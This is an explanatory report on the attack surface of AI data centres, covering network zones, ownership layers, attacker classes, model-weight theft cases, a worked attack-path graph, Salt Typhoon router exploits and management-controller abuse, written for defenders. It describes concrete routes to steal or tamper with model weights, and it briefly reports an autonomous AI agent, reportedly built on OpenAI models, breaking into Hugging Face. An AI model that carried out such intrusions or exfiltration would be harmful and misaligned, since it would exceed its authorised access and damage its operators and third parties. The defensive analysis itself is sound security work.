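# The attack surface of AI data centres: networks, vendor devices and support staff

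## What an AI data centre contains, who runs it and who might attack it

An AI data centre is one or more buildings whose computers train artificial intelligence models and run them for users. It differs from an ordinary data centre mostly in its processors. Most of the computation is done by accelerators, which are chips designed for AI calculation, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). A very fast internal network, called the accelerator fabric, connects them so that they work as one machine. Companies develop the leading models on clusters of hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

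The most valuable thing on the site is usually the set of files holding the model weights, a very long list of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without paying to train it. The thief still needs computing power, which RAND said cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit. The thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

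A system's attack surface is all the points where an outsider or insider could enter it, alter it or take something from it. An attack path is a chain of steps from one of those points to the thing the attacker wants. A badly protected camera is part of the attack surface whatever it connects to, but it starts an attack path to the model weights only if an attacker can get from the camera's network to the machines that hold them.

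### From the fence to the stored model

An AI data centre has a fence, a gate and guards. The fence encloses a substation that draws grid power, transformers, batteries for short power cuts, generators for long ones, and pumps and chillers that remove heat. Computers and controllers run this equipment, and others run the fire alarms, cameras and door locks. Together they make up the building systems, also called operational technology. Models don't pass through these systems, but the accelerators stop without the power and cooling they control.

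Telecommunications carriers run optical fibre into the site, usually by more than one route, to a room where it connects to the site's routers. The data hall beyond that room contains rows of racks. A rack is a tall cabinet of servers, network switches and power units, and in many newer halls it also has pipes for liquid coolant.

Each server contains ordinary processors, several accelerators, network cards and disks. It also contains a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets staff control the server remotely, even when the server is switched off. BMCs connect to a management network separate from the one that carries the AI work. Almost every component runs firmware, which is software stored in the component itself that runs beneath or separately from the operating system. Wiping a server's disks and reinstalling its operating system therefore leaves the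 firmware in its components untouched.

The model's weights are held in many places in the data centre, so guarding only the central storage system protects just one of them. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each would fill one terabyte, in line with the terabyte sizes that RAND assumed for frontier models, meaning the most capable of their time. An accelerator with 192 gigabytes of memory cannot hold that much, so at least six must share each running copy, and a busy service runs many copies at once. During training, software also saves checkpoints, which are snapshots of the unfinished model, so that a breakdown does not lose the whole run.

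The size of the weights helps the defender somewhat, a point both RAND and IAPS make. An engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not a terabyte of weights. The size of the advantage depends on the speed of the connection. Copying a terabyte out of the data centre takes more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, but about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

### NIST's four zones

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency whose security guidance many companies follow voluntarily, has begun to describe AI data centres systematically. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides an AI data centre into four zones by function, adapting a scheme that NIST drew up for scientific supercomputers. NIST published this first draft, numbered SP 800-239, on 27 July 2026 and, according to the draft's notice, took comments until 25 September.

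The computing zone prepares training data, trains models and answers requests. It contains the accelerators and two kinds of fast network, one that links accelerators within a rack (such as Nvidia's NVLink) and one that connects the racks. It also runs a lot of software, from the chip makers' drivers to libraries such as PyTorch.

The storage zone holds raw data, checkpoints and finished models, in layers ranging from fast local disks to cheap bulk storage. Data also moves in and out of the zone. Datasets arrive from external systems, models may go to partners, and a running model may fetch company documents or database entries while it generates an answer.

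Users and administrators log in through the access zone. Because an AI service may take requests from the public, whereas a supercomputer admits only a limited group of researchers, this zone also has a gateway that checks each request and passes it to a suitable server. Separate machines move large datasets in and out. Guo and Tomlinson think all this makes the zone more exposed than a supercomputer's access zone.

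Administrators use the management zone to configure the computing machines, storage and networks, schedule jobs and control who may log in. The zone also holds the security team's logs and alarms, and the management controllers connect to it. An intruder with full control of the zone could therefore command the other zones and tamper with the records of those commands.

The zones describe functions rather than physical locations, so one machine can span two zones. A server is in the computing zone, while the management controller on its motherboard is in the management zone. A gateway may also be in the computing zone, for example where AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) call other models.

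Guo and Tomlinson limit the draft to the computing environment. They leave the site perimeter, the building and its physical infrastructure, the operational technology for power and cooling, the supply chain and the personnel to a related effort, although their list of threats still includes supply chains and insiders. They also say they will use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably, which could lead readers to think the draft covers the whole data centre. A company could carry out every recommendation in the draft and truthfully report that it had followed NIST's analysis of AI data centres without having checked who services its cooling equipment.

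### Who owns and operates each layer

Some AI companies own their sites, and others rent. In colocation, a company rents space, power and cooling in another company's building and installs its own machines. A cloud operator rents out the machines as well. In both cases the customer is a tenant, an organisation that runs its work on machines or floor space owned by another. The machines' owner may have no engineers nearby, so the building's operator often supplies remote hands, on-site staff who handle a customer's equipment on request.

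The table shows common arrangements, but contracts vary. In the table's rented case, an AI company rents machines from a cloud operator, which rents its hall from a landlord.

| Layer | Site owned by the AI company | Rented site |
|---|---|---|
| Land, fence, guards | AI company owns; a security contractor often supplies the guards | Landlord owns and hires the guards |
| Power and cooling | AI company owns; equipment makers and contractors maintain; the utility owns the incoming line | Landlord owns and operates; its contractors maintain |
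| Building controls, cameras, doors | AI company operates; the installer may keep remote access | Landlord operates; the cloud operator may add its own locks and cameras |
| Outside fibre and routers | Carrier owns the fibre; AI company owns the routers | Carrier owns the fibre; landlord runs the room where cables meet; cloud operator owns the routers |
| Servers and storage | AI company owns; server and storage makers repair and supply firmware | Cloud operator owns; makers repair; the landlord's remote hands may assist |
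| Accelerators and fabric | AI company owns; chip maker supplies firmware and drivers | Cloud operator owns; chip maker supplies firmware and drivers; AI company uses |
| Management network and controllers | AI company operates | Cloud operator operates; AI company sees little or nothing |
| Training and serving software | AI company operates | AI company operates, or buys it as a service from the cloud operator |
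| Model weights | AI company owns and holds | AI company owns; the files lie on the cloud operator's machines |

When the data centre is rented, the company with the most to lose from a stolen model controls the fewest layers. It cannot inspect the management network, and it has no contract with the technician who replaces a failed pump. Owning the site removes the landlord and the cloud operator, but the chip maker, server maker, carrier and maintenance firms remain.

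Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "Trust Dilemma" on shared machines. Users want their data kept private, the model's owner wants the weights protected, and the infrastructure operator has to guard against hostile code from its tenants. Each depends on the other two but can check little of what they do. Attestation, a cryptographic proof from a device of which hardware and firmware it is running, helps with the parts that support it, but it doesn't cover people with physical access to the rack. The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, reads the draft as making security a shared responsibility of operators, tenants and model owners, but notes that the measures the draft discusses fall more heavily on operators.

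An intrusion in October 2026 followed a chain of this kind. Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, kept its development machines with an outside cloud provider. Attackers broke into the provider and from there reached Fireworks' machines on 24 October (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). Notion, an office software maker and Fireworks customer, heard of the incident on 2 November. Four days later it learned that the attackers might have reached the data of its own customers, who were three contracts away from the cloud provider.

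Scale adds to the difficulty. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in the densest sites fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a training run of several weeks. Even if each of 100,000 accelerators needed a repair only once in ten years, the site would average about 27 repairs a day. Software can route work around many faults, but eventually someone with site access has to bring a spare part to the rack. Every idle hour costs money, so managers have a reason to let that person in quickly.

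Constant failures also make attacks harder to recognise. Servers restart unexpectedly every day. Some defective chips pass the factory's tests and then return wrong results without an error message, a fault known as silent data corruption. An investigator who finds wrong numbers in a training run has to consider a bad chip before sabotage, because a bad chip is usually the likelier cause.

AI data centres are also being built quickly. IAPS found that the US companies behind them raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and planned to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year after that. Adding protection to a finished building costs more than designing it in, so a hasty decision about cable routes or suppliers can affect a site for years. IAPS ranks weaknesses whose defence is spread across several vendors and providers among the most urgent to fix. That judgement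 seems sound, because each firm can fulfil its own contract and still leave security work that no contract covers.

### Theft, tampering and disruption

An attacker may want to take, change or stop something, and an entry point that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

An attacker who wants to steal data needs a way into the systems that hold it and a way to get it out. Model weights are the obvious target, but thieves can also sell training data, source code, passwords and computing time. In what security firms call LLMjacking, criminals steal the digital keys to a company's AI service and resell the access. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day at some victims.

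An attacker needs write access to tamper with a model, and the change usually has to stay hidden. The attacker might plant false examples in the training data or alter finished weights so that the model misbehaves in chosen situations. Very little data has to leave the building, so an alarm for large outgoing transfers will probably miss the tampering.

Disruption requires the least access. An attacker who can switch off the cooling does not need to reach a server, so the building systems matter even where no cable connects them to the computers. Disruption is also the hardest to hide, though the victim may at first mistake it for a breakdown.

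RAND studied only theft of the weights, including copying and imitation, while IAPS studied only theft and sabotage at the level of the data centre. An assessor who finds a good score against theft or a well-guarded storage zone still knows little about whether someone could shut the site down.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attacks by "operational capacity", meaning the people, time, money and prior access behind one operation:

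- OC1, amateur attempts: one capable person working for several days with up to $1,000.
- OC2, professional opportunistic efforts: one such person with some tools already in place, several weeks and up to $10,000.
- OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats: about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a single employee who already has access.
- OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, chiefly state agencies: about a hundred people, a year and up to $10 million.
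- OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions: about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion.

RAND treats the classes as points on a continuum. Each class describes an operation rather than an organisation, so the same intelligence service might mount an OC4 operation against a company this year and an OC5 operation next year if the company's model became more important. RAND also defines five corresponding security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop the most capable states, and had experts estimate which classes could carry out which kinds of attack.

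Among state attackers, IAPS is mainly concerned with China and Russia. It notes that Chinese state-sponsored groups have stayed undetected in important American networks for months or years, and it judges that AI data centres are not on course to withstand attackers that capable.

RAND's 2024 scale counts people, which fits less well now that AI agents can do some of the work. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for others, attributed a break-in to an autonomous AI agent. The German broadcaster DW reported that OpenAI had confirmed its own models were behind it. Guo and Tomlinson also count agents among the possible insiders, since a company that deploys an agent inside its systems gives it access much as it would an employee.

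### The public record of model theft

The first well-known losses of model weights were leaks. RAND counted one leading model, or perhaps two, that had leaked irretrievably by the time of its study, which cites a language model from Meta in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Meta had given its weights to outside researchers and Mistral had given a customer early access, so neither leak required breaking into a data centre.

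Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that they knew of no confirmed and publicly documented case of actual theft as of December 2025, although intruders had breached AI companies in other ways. That statement now needs qualifying because of Fireworks.

The attackers in the Fireworks case struck twice in October 2026, first with stolen internal credentials and then through the outside cloud provider. On 9 November the company confirmed that the damage extended to "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). 杨's Chinese account of the same notice, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), more specifically lists unfinished model weights among the data the intruders accessed. The reports disagree about the sequence, as Claims Journal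 ties the incomplete models to the first breach, while Greig places the loss of datasets and other AI data in the second.

A victim has admitted that intruders reached model weights on commercial AI infrastructure. The weights were from customers' partly trained models at a service company. Access does not prove that the intruders took a usable copy. The group apparently wanted access to resell, so the weights may have been incidental. No confirmed theft of a frontier developer's finished weights had become public by early December 2026.

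Distillation is a separate kind of attack, in which an outsider sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. This produces an imitation without taking the original weights. US agencies accused six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The questions arrive through the access zone and look like ordinary requests, so better locks on the racks would not stop them.

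The small number of known thefts may understate how many have happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft, and an owner who does notice may not disclose it. After a significant breach in 2023, OpenAI decided not to notify the authorities because it judged that the attacker had acted alone and had no ties to a foreign government. At the time of the IAPS study, most AI companies had no duty to report incidents.

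## Mapping the networks and the links between them

Drawings of an AI data centre usually show its networks as separate boxes. Finding the attack paths requires listing every network on the site, including the minor ones that no drawing shows, and then working out which machines on each network can open a connection to machines on another.

### The networks, one by one

The AI company or its cloud operator runs the internet-facing service, which carries customers' questions to the model and returns its answers. Customers' software nearly always encrypts the traffic as far as the gateway and sends a secret key that identifies the account. The gateway decrypts each request to check it, and some operators leave the traffic unencrypted from there on. An intruder who controls the gateway can read the conversations passing through it and send their own requests to the model servers. Guo and Tomlinson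 list poor authentication, poor security settings and incomplete inventories of interfaces among the gateway's main weaknesses. A network map will probably omit any interface that isn't in the inventory.

The accelerator fabric carries slices of the model's weights, intermediate results and, during training, gradients, which are the corrections that accelerators apply to the weights. The fabric is normally run by the accelerators' owner and relies on remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving the other's operating system. RDMA usually sends data unencrypted, along with the keys that permit access to a region of memory, so operators depend on keeping outsiders off the fabric. An intruder on one attached machine may be able to collect weights from others quickly, since a terabyte takes 20 seconds to transfer at 400 gigabits per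 second.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) compares existing standards with the needs of AI training sites and finds that accelerator fabrics have no points at which defenders can inspect traffic or enforce rules. Monitoring tools from ordinary office networks may not cope with the volume of traffic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft for sites meant to withstand attacks by the most capable states, would require hardware encryption on every link between accelerators that handle the most sensitive models.

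The storage network moves datasets, checkpoints and finished models between the disks and the computing machines. The owner of the servers usually runs this network too. Object storage, in which programs fetch each item by name, normally uses encrypted connections and signed requests. Some of the faster file systems send data unencrypted and accept whatever user ID the requesting computer supplies. Encrypting the disks does not stop an intruder on an authorised machine, because the storage system decrypts files before sending them. The intruder gets the model weights as complete files and, with write access, could replace them.

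The company that runs the servers also runs the management network, which administrators use to configure, restart and repair everything else. Modern tools encrypt their sessions, but old equipment still uses old protocols. For example, early versions of SNMP, a protocol for reading and changing device settings, send their password unencrypted. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends treating the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems whose loss brings down everything that depends on them. Some management controllers share the server's ordinary network port, which connects them to a second network without an extra cable.

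Pumps, chillers, circuit breakers, cameras and door readers exchange readings and commands over the building networks. On a rented site, the landlord or its contractors run these networks. The traditional versions of Modbus and BACnet, two common protocols, do not encrypt commands or reliably check who sent them. An intruder on the building networks can interfere with power and cooling, but needs a link to another network to reach the model weights.

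The corporate network connects laptops, email, source code and the login system that other networks rely on to identify staff. The company's IT department runs it and encrypts most of the traffic. Employees on this network open attachments from strangers, which can give an intruder control of a laptop. If the laptop belongs to an administrator, the intruder can wait until the administrator logs in to the management network and then use the same session.

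Carrier circuits bring in internet traffic and private lines. On a private line, the carrier keeps each customer's traffic separate but does not normally encrypt it, so an intruder in the carrier's routers can copy anything the customer has left unencrypted. The circuit connects the carrier's provider edge router to a customer edge router at the customer's end, which either the carrier or the customer may own. In a colocation building, tenants can also connect to each other or to a cloud operator by cross-connect, a cable that the landlord runs from one tenant's equipment to another's.

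Fibre between an AI company's own sites carries backups, datasets, administrators' sessions and sometimes training traffic. The company may own or lease the fibre, and whether the traffic is encrypted depends on what its engineers installed. They may also have set each site's firewalls to accept all traffic from the other, which would let an intruder at the less protected site reach the better protected one.

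Radio and telephone links are the easiest to miss because a cable plan doesn't show most of them. Guards carry handheld radios, staff use Wi-Fi, and lifts and alarm panels may have telephone lines. A generator or chiller may contain a cellular modem that lets its maker monitor the equipment's condition. Well-configured Wi-Fi encrypts traffic and authenticates each user. A cellular connection normally encrypts traffic only between the modem and the carrier's network, and old analogue radios don't encrypt anything. Someone who listens to the guards' radios can learn their movements, which helps in planning a break-in. Someone who takes over a modem can reach whatever equipment it connects to. Thiergart and colleagues would ban wireless devices from secure areas and require staff to remove or disable the wireless parts in any equipment there.

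### From a list to a graph

A graph can show how an intruder could move from one of these networks to the next. Each machine is a node, and an arrow runs from A to B if someone who controls A could open a connection to B or otherwise make B do something. The direction matters because a firewall may let A open connections to B but block connections from B to A.

Some arrows on the map point the opposite way from the network connection. Suppose a monitoring program contacts its vendor's server every minute and installs any update it finds there. The connections through the firewall are all outgoing, but whoever controls the vendor's server can control the program. The map therefore needs an arrow from the vendor's server to the machine running the program.

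The links on the map come from several records, none of which is complete. The equipment inventory lists machines, and the servers can report how many network cards they have. Routers and firewalls hold the rules about which devices may contact each other. Switches record the hardware address of every device that has recently sent traffic through each port, so they reveal machines that the inventory omits. Traffic logs show connections that the rules were supposed to prevent. Finally, someone has to walk through the building, open cabinets and look for cables and aerials.

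A site with 10,000 machines has almost 100 million possible arrows, since each machine could connect to 9,999 others. Mapping software therefore groups machines that have the same rules and connections. To find what an attacker can reach, the software marks every machine one arrow away from the entry point, then every machine one arrow away from those, and stops when a round adds no new machines. Running the search backwards from the weights finds every machine from which an intruder could reach them.

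The first search should assume that an attacker can take over any machine they can contact. This overstates the danger, because many connections lead only to a login page that works properly. But a researcher may publish a flaw in that login page next month, and the map should already show what an attacker could reach through it.

The following made-up site has ten nodes, counting the whole internet as one. A jump server is a machine that administrators must log in to before reaching the management network.

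| From | To | Purpose of the link | On the company's drawing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | AI gateway | Customers' requests | Yes |
| AI gateway | Model server | Requests that pass the checks | Yes |
| Model server | Weight store | Loading the model | Yes |
| Internet | Office laptop | Email and web pages | Yes |
| Office laptop | Jump server | Administrator's login, with a hardware key | Yes |
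| Jump server | Management server | Administration | Yes |
| Management server | Model server | Configuration and repair | Yes |
| Management server | Weight store | Configuration and repair | Yes |
| Internet | Maintenance firm's computer | Email and web pages | Yes |
| Maintenance firm's computer | Cooling workstation | Remote support | Yes |
| Cooling workstation | Temperature monitor | Room and coolant readings | Yes |
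| Temperature monitor | Management server | Server temperatures, through a second network card | No |

The drawing shows two routes an attacker could take from the internet to the weight store. One passes through the gateway and the model server. The other starts at an office laptop and passes through the jump server, which requires a hardware key. The company has spent its security budget on those two routes. The maintenance firm logs in to the cooling workstation with only a password, which the company accepts because an intruder there would get no further than the temperature monitor.

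The temperature monitor has two network cards. An engineer added the second so that one screen could show the temperature of both the rooms and the servers. Before that, six nodes could reach the weight store: the internet, the gateway, the model server, the laptop, the jump server and the management server. Now all nine other nodes can. The new cable links nine new pairs of machines, because each of three machines on the cooling side (the firm's computer, the workstation and the monitor) can now reach each of three on the computing side (the management server, the model server and the weight store).

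The new route from the internet to the weights is probably the best of the three for an attacker, because it avoids both the gateway's checks and the hardware key. A tool that ranked routes by length would put it last, since it is five arrows long and the others are three and four.

An intruder who controls the monitor can log in to it from the cooling side and open a new connection from its other card, so turning off traffic forwarding on the monitor would not close the route. The company could remove that card and have the management server send temperatures out to the monitor instead, with a firewall rule that blocks connections in the other direction. It could have found the problem earlier by querying every server for its network cards and checking which servers had addresses on more than one network.

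A vendor's cellular modem would create a link that bypasses the company's firewall. If the chiller's maker had fitted one to the cooling workstation, the map would need an arrow from the mobile network straight to that workstation. The firewall logs would never show the modem's traffic, but evidence of the modem might turn up in the maintenance contract, a bill for a SIM card or a search of the cabinet.

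### Routers, firewalls and VPN gateways as entry points

The example shows firewalls only as rules that allow or forbid arrows. But firewalls, routers and virtual private network (VPN) gateways are all computers with their own software, passwords and flaws, and they have to be exposed to the internet to do their jobs. Staff use VPN gateways to connect from outside over an encrypted channel. All three kinds of device belong on the map as nodes, with arrows to every network they connect to.

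The Salt Typhoon intrusions show what an attacker can do from such a node. Salt Typhoon is the security industry's name for a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group whose campaign against telephone and internet carriers became public in 2024. The fullest technical account is *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (NSA, 2025), an advisory the US National Security Agency issued with agencies from twelve other countries. The agencies say the activity it describes only partly overlaps with what companies call Salt Typhoon. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2025) said the advisory drew on investigations in several countries through July 2025.

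The hackers had "considerable success" with flaws that were already public, and investigators had seen no use of zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the maker. The advisory asks defenders to give priority to these:

| Product | Job on the network | What the flaw allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Ivanti Connect Secure and Policy Secure (CVE-2024-21887) | VPN and access gateways | Running commands, commonly after a second flaw had bypassed the login |
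| Palo Alto Networks firewalls with GlobalProtect (CVE-2024-3400) | Firewall and VPN gateway | Running code without logging in |
| Cisco IOS XE (CVE-2023-20198 and CVE-2023-20273) | Software for routers and switches | Creating an administrator's account without logging in, then taking full control |
| Cisco Smart Install (CVE-2018-0171) | Set-up feature for switches | Running code from a distance |

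The Cisco Smart Install flaw had been public for about seven years when the advisory appeared. The list stops in mid-2025, and the agencies said at the time that it was incomplete. They suspected the hackers might also target other products, including Fortinet, Juniper and SonicWall firewalls and devices from Sierra Wireless, which makes cellular modems and routers.

Once inside a router, the hackers made it easy to return. They added their own addresses to its list of allowed addresses, opened extra login services on unusual ports and set up tunnels, which carry one kind of network traffic inside another. On some Cisco devices, they ran their tools in a small Linux environment meant for add-on software, where few defenders look.

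The hackers then collected passwords. Large networks often have a central server that checks administrators' logins to every router. The hackers recorded this login traffic, and sometimes changed a router's settings to send login attempts to a machine they controlled. In at least one case, the secret that protected the logins was stored in the router's settings in a form that anyone could reverse. With an administrator's password, the hackers could move to other routers. They could also make a router copy its traffic to them, using a standard feature that engineers need for fault-finding.

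According to the advisory, the hackers break into devices regardless of who owns them, because a device at a company that doesn't interest them may give them a route to one that does. They also move along trusted private links, including those between a carrier and its customer. A data centre's map should therefore show a carrier's circuit as a path into the site and include a small office's forgotten router.

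NSA and its partners recommend comparing each device's running settings with the last approved version. They also want administrators to account for every tunnel that crosses a boundary, and to investigate any login from one router to another, which normal administration rarely requires. They warn against removing intruders piecemeal, because closing one way in alerts the hackers. Where possible, defenders should find every way in first and then close them all together.

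Keeping these devices up to date would have stopped much of this. Marc Rogers, a telecommunications security specialist, made this point in Defense One's *Comcast among firms likely hit by China's Salt Typhoon hackers, sources say* (2025), where he asked why operators talk of replacing equipment that they have not patched. But patching alone is not enough, because an update closes the flaw without removing any account or tunnel that an intruder has already added. Guo and Tomlinson also report that the average time between the publication of a flaw and its first use in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018.

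### Confirmed victims and reported ones

In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that hackers affiliated with China had compromised several telecommunications companies. The hackers had stolen call records, accessed the private communications of a limited number of people and copied information about court-ordered surveillance, all of which are usual targets for an intelligence service. No account of the campaign describes a theft of model weights, but it matters to AI companies because of the access the hackers gained to telecommunications networks.

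Official statements are less clear about which companies the group entered. The August 2025 advisory named no victims (The Washington Times, 2025). News accounts do name them, but their lists differ. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) lists AT&T, Verizon and Lumen. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) lists AT&T, Verizon, Viasat, Charter and Windstream, and says the group compromised hundreds of companies. An earlier Defense One report made the weaker claim that hundreds of organisations had received notice of a potential compromise in December 2024.

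The start date is also uncertain. An FBI official told The Washington Times that Salt Typhoon had been active since at least 2019, while the advisory dates the activity from 2021. The US government was warned in 2022 that the weaknesses had made the situation "perilous", according to Claims Journal's *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (2026).

TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026), drawing on the company's own report, describes how intruders entered T-Mobile's network over a connection from an outside fixed-line provider and posed as a trusted router at the network's edge. T-Mobile says it contained them among the network devices, before they reached customers' calls or messages. After months of searching, its security chief and three colleagues cut the cable of a compromised system at a data centre in Bellevue, Washington. TeleSemana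 cautions that the company has not published enough detail for outsiders to verify the extent of the attack, but the route is a clear example of a link from one company's network into another's. A possible remedy is to require routers on such links to prove their identity cryptographically.

The evidence about data-centre operators is much thinner. In June 2025, one anonymous person told Defense One that CISA believed Digital Realty might have been compromised. Digital Realty, one of the largest colocation companies, has more than 300 data centres, and its clients include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Two other anonymous people said that the NSA had judged Comcast a likely victim. CISA and the NSA declined to comment, and neither company responded. The claim about Comcast gained some support a month later, when the security firm Recorded Future identified compromised devices that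 likely belonged to seven telecommunications companies, including Comcast (Claims Journal, 2025).

Salt Typhoon has not been confirmed to have broken into Digital Realty, but the lack of confirmation is little reassurance. Sources told Defense One that the FBI's and CISA's lists of victims did not match, and one said that outside lawyers at two big carriers had told staff not to look for signs of the group.

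Intruders who actually compromised a colocation operator could watch data that does not normally cross the public internet, such as files moving from a tenant's storage into a cloud, Eric Hanselman, an analyst at S&P Global Market Intelligence, told Defense One. Companies may protect that traffic less carefully because it never leaves networks they consider private. How much the intruders could read would depend on which of the operator's systems they had entered and whether the tenant had encrypted the traffic. An AI company that copies checkpoints over an unencrypted cross-connect would risk the greatest loss.

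A tenant may also share a data centre with companies it would not want there. The House Select Committee on China's *Stranger Pings* (2026) examined three Chinese state-owned carriers that had lost or failed to get US licences between 2019 and 2022. The orders against them covered certain services but did not require them to remove equipment or leave data centres. China Mobile's US subsidiary alone listed 39 points of presence (places where it kept equipment and connected to other networks) across 27 facilities. According to Defense One's *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (2026), the committee said these sites linked the subsidiary to carriers and to private networks used by major US technology companies.

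The committee also found that the network of an affiliate, China Mobile International, appeared at least 192 times in routes to servers that CISA had linked to Salt Typhoon. It acknowledged that this was not definitive evidence, and it did not accuse the US staff of taking part. China's embassy objected that the United States was stretching the idea of national security to target Chinese companies.

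Nearly 109,000 incidents from January 2018 to May 2025 are more relevant to a data centre's map. In these, networks linked to China or Hong Kong announced US internet addresses as their own. Networks use such announcements to decide where to send traffic and have traditionally accepted them largely on trust, so a false one can send traffic through a stranger's equipment. The committee classed the incidents as likely hijacks but acknowledged that some may have been mistakes. Either way, the owner of the traffic cannot rely on the path it takes. End-to-end encryption protects the contents on any path if each end also checks the other's identity.

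### Training one model at several sites

An AI company may want to train a model on more accelerators than one site can power and cool. Guo and Tomlinson describe how it can link several data centres and train the model across them. Their example is Microsoft, which connects its sites with a network of dedicated fibre-optic cables.

The links between sites have to be very fast. In a common arrangement, each site holds a copy of the model, trains it on its own share of the data and then combines its gradients with those from the other sites. For a model with a trillion weights and two bytes per gradient, one full set of gradients is two terabytes, which takes ten seconds to send over a link of 1.6 terabits per second. Distance adds a delay of about five milliseconds per 1,000 kilometres, the time light takes to travel through the optical fibre. Engineers can compress the gradients or combine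 them less often, but training still requires far more capacity than ordinary office traffic.

Such a link could carry a terabyte in five seconds, so the size of the weights no longer helps the defender. An alarm for unusually large transfers would be of little use, because the link routinely carries large transfers.

Guo and Tomlinson warn that connecting sites exposes internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers could intercept the traffic. They also mention man-in-the-middle attacks, in which the attacker secretly relays messages between two parties and can change them on the way. Dedicated cables reduce this risk but don't remove it, because they run for long distances under land that the company doesn't guard and through huts where equipment amplifies the signal. A skilled attacker with physical access to a fibre can draw off a little of the light without breaking the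 connection. If the link is unencrypted, the attacker can copy the model by recording a checkpoint on its way to another site. An attacker who can also change gradients in transit can spoil the training, or perhaps steer it.

Operators can encrypt such a link with inline encryptors, devices at each end that encrypt all outgoing traffic and decrypt all incoming traffic. Thiergart and colleagues want at least two at each end, in series and from different suppliers. They wrote their draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants AI companies to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Former government officials and security staff from leading AI companies contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

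With two encryptors, the inner device encrypts the data and the outer device encrypts the result, so an attacker who defeats the outer one finds only the inner one's encrypted output. The draft bases the requirement on an NSA "Rule of Two". If an attacker had a one-in-twenty chance of holding a working flaw for each device, the chance of holding flaws for both would be one in 400 if the two chances were independent. They may not be independent, because different manufacturers sometimes buy the same chip or use the same software library, and the same administrator, whose password could be stolen, may manage both devices. Using different suppliers is therefore not enough to show that the second encryptor adds much protection.

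Each encryptor must also use a cryptographic module validated to Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US government standard. Level 3 includes protection against physical tampering. The NSA certifies stronger "Type 1" devices, but only government bodies and their contractors can get them. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether Level 3 is enough against attackers of this class, and how to provide spares for encryptors that fail closed, meaning they block all traffic when they break. Failing closed protects the data but can halt a training run, so managers will be tempted to install a bypass.

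Under the draft, even two encryptors are not enough to protect the most sensitive weights. Machines with direct access to those weights belong in a "Weight Enclave", an isolated network inside a single facility. No network link may join one enclave directly to another. Transfers above an enclave's limit on outbound data must go by encrypted physical media, such as a box of disks under guard. Researchers use the wider network around the enclaves for code, experiments and less dangerous models, and the double encryptors protect that network.

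This rule conflicts with the way companies now train across sites. Sites that combined gradients every ten seconds would do so 8,640 times a day. As a speculative alternative, Thiergart and colleagues suggest combining gradients once a day by carrying disks between sites. They concede that the rule may make training across sites infeasible.

They also leave open whether the rule is necessary. In their draft, they ask for evidence on whether anyone can adequately secure a long-distance connection against states, even with several validated encryptors in series. If so, companies could stop using the disks and train over the fibre. Otherwise, a company that wants this level of protection has to fit the accelerators for its most sensitive training into one facility and power them there.

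Few companies aim that high now, but the draft's questions are useful for any link between sites. The map should show who owns the fibre and every hut along it, where encryption starts and stops, and who holds the keys. The encryptors need their own nodes on the map because they are edge devices with firmware and management ports, like the VPN gateways that Salt Typhoon's hackers used to get in. Traffic is unencrypted between the inner encryptor and the servers, so anyone with access to that stretch of cable can bypass both encryptors.

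## Checking management controllers and server firmware

The map needs two nodes for every server, one for the server and one for the management controller on its motherboard. The controller has its own processor, memory, storage, operating system (often a form of Linux) and accounts. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, HD Moore called the controller "an always-on server attached to your server". Moore's company, runZero, makes software that finds and identifies devices on networks.

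### What a controller can do, and why it is hard to clean

An administrator who logs in to the controller can turn the server on or off, see its screen, type on its keyboard and replace its firmware. They can also attach a disk image over the network, which the server treats as a USB drive, and start the server from that image instead of its own disk. Engineers need these features to repair a crashed server remotely. An intruder with the administrator's password can use them too, without exploiting a software flaw. If the server stores model weights on unencrypted disks, the intruder could start it from their own disk image and copy the weights.

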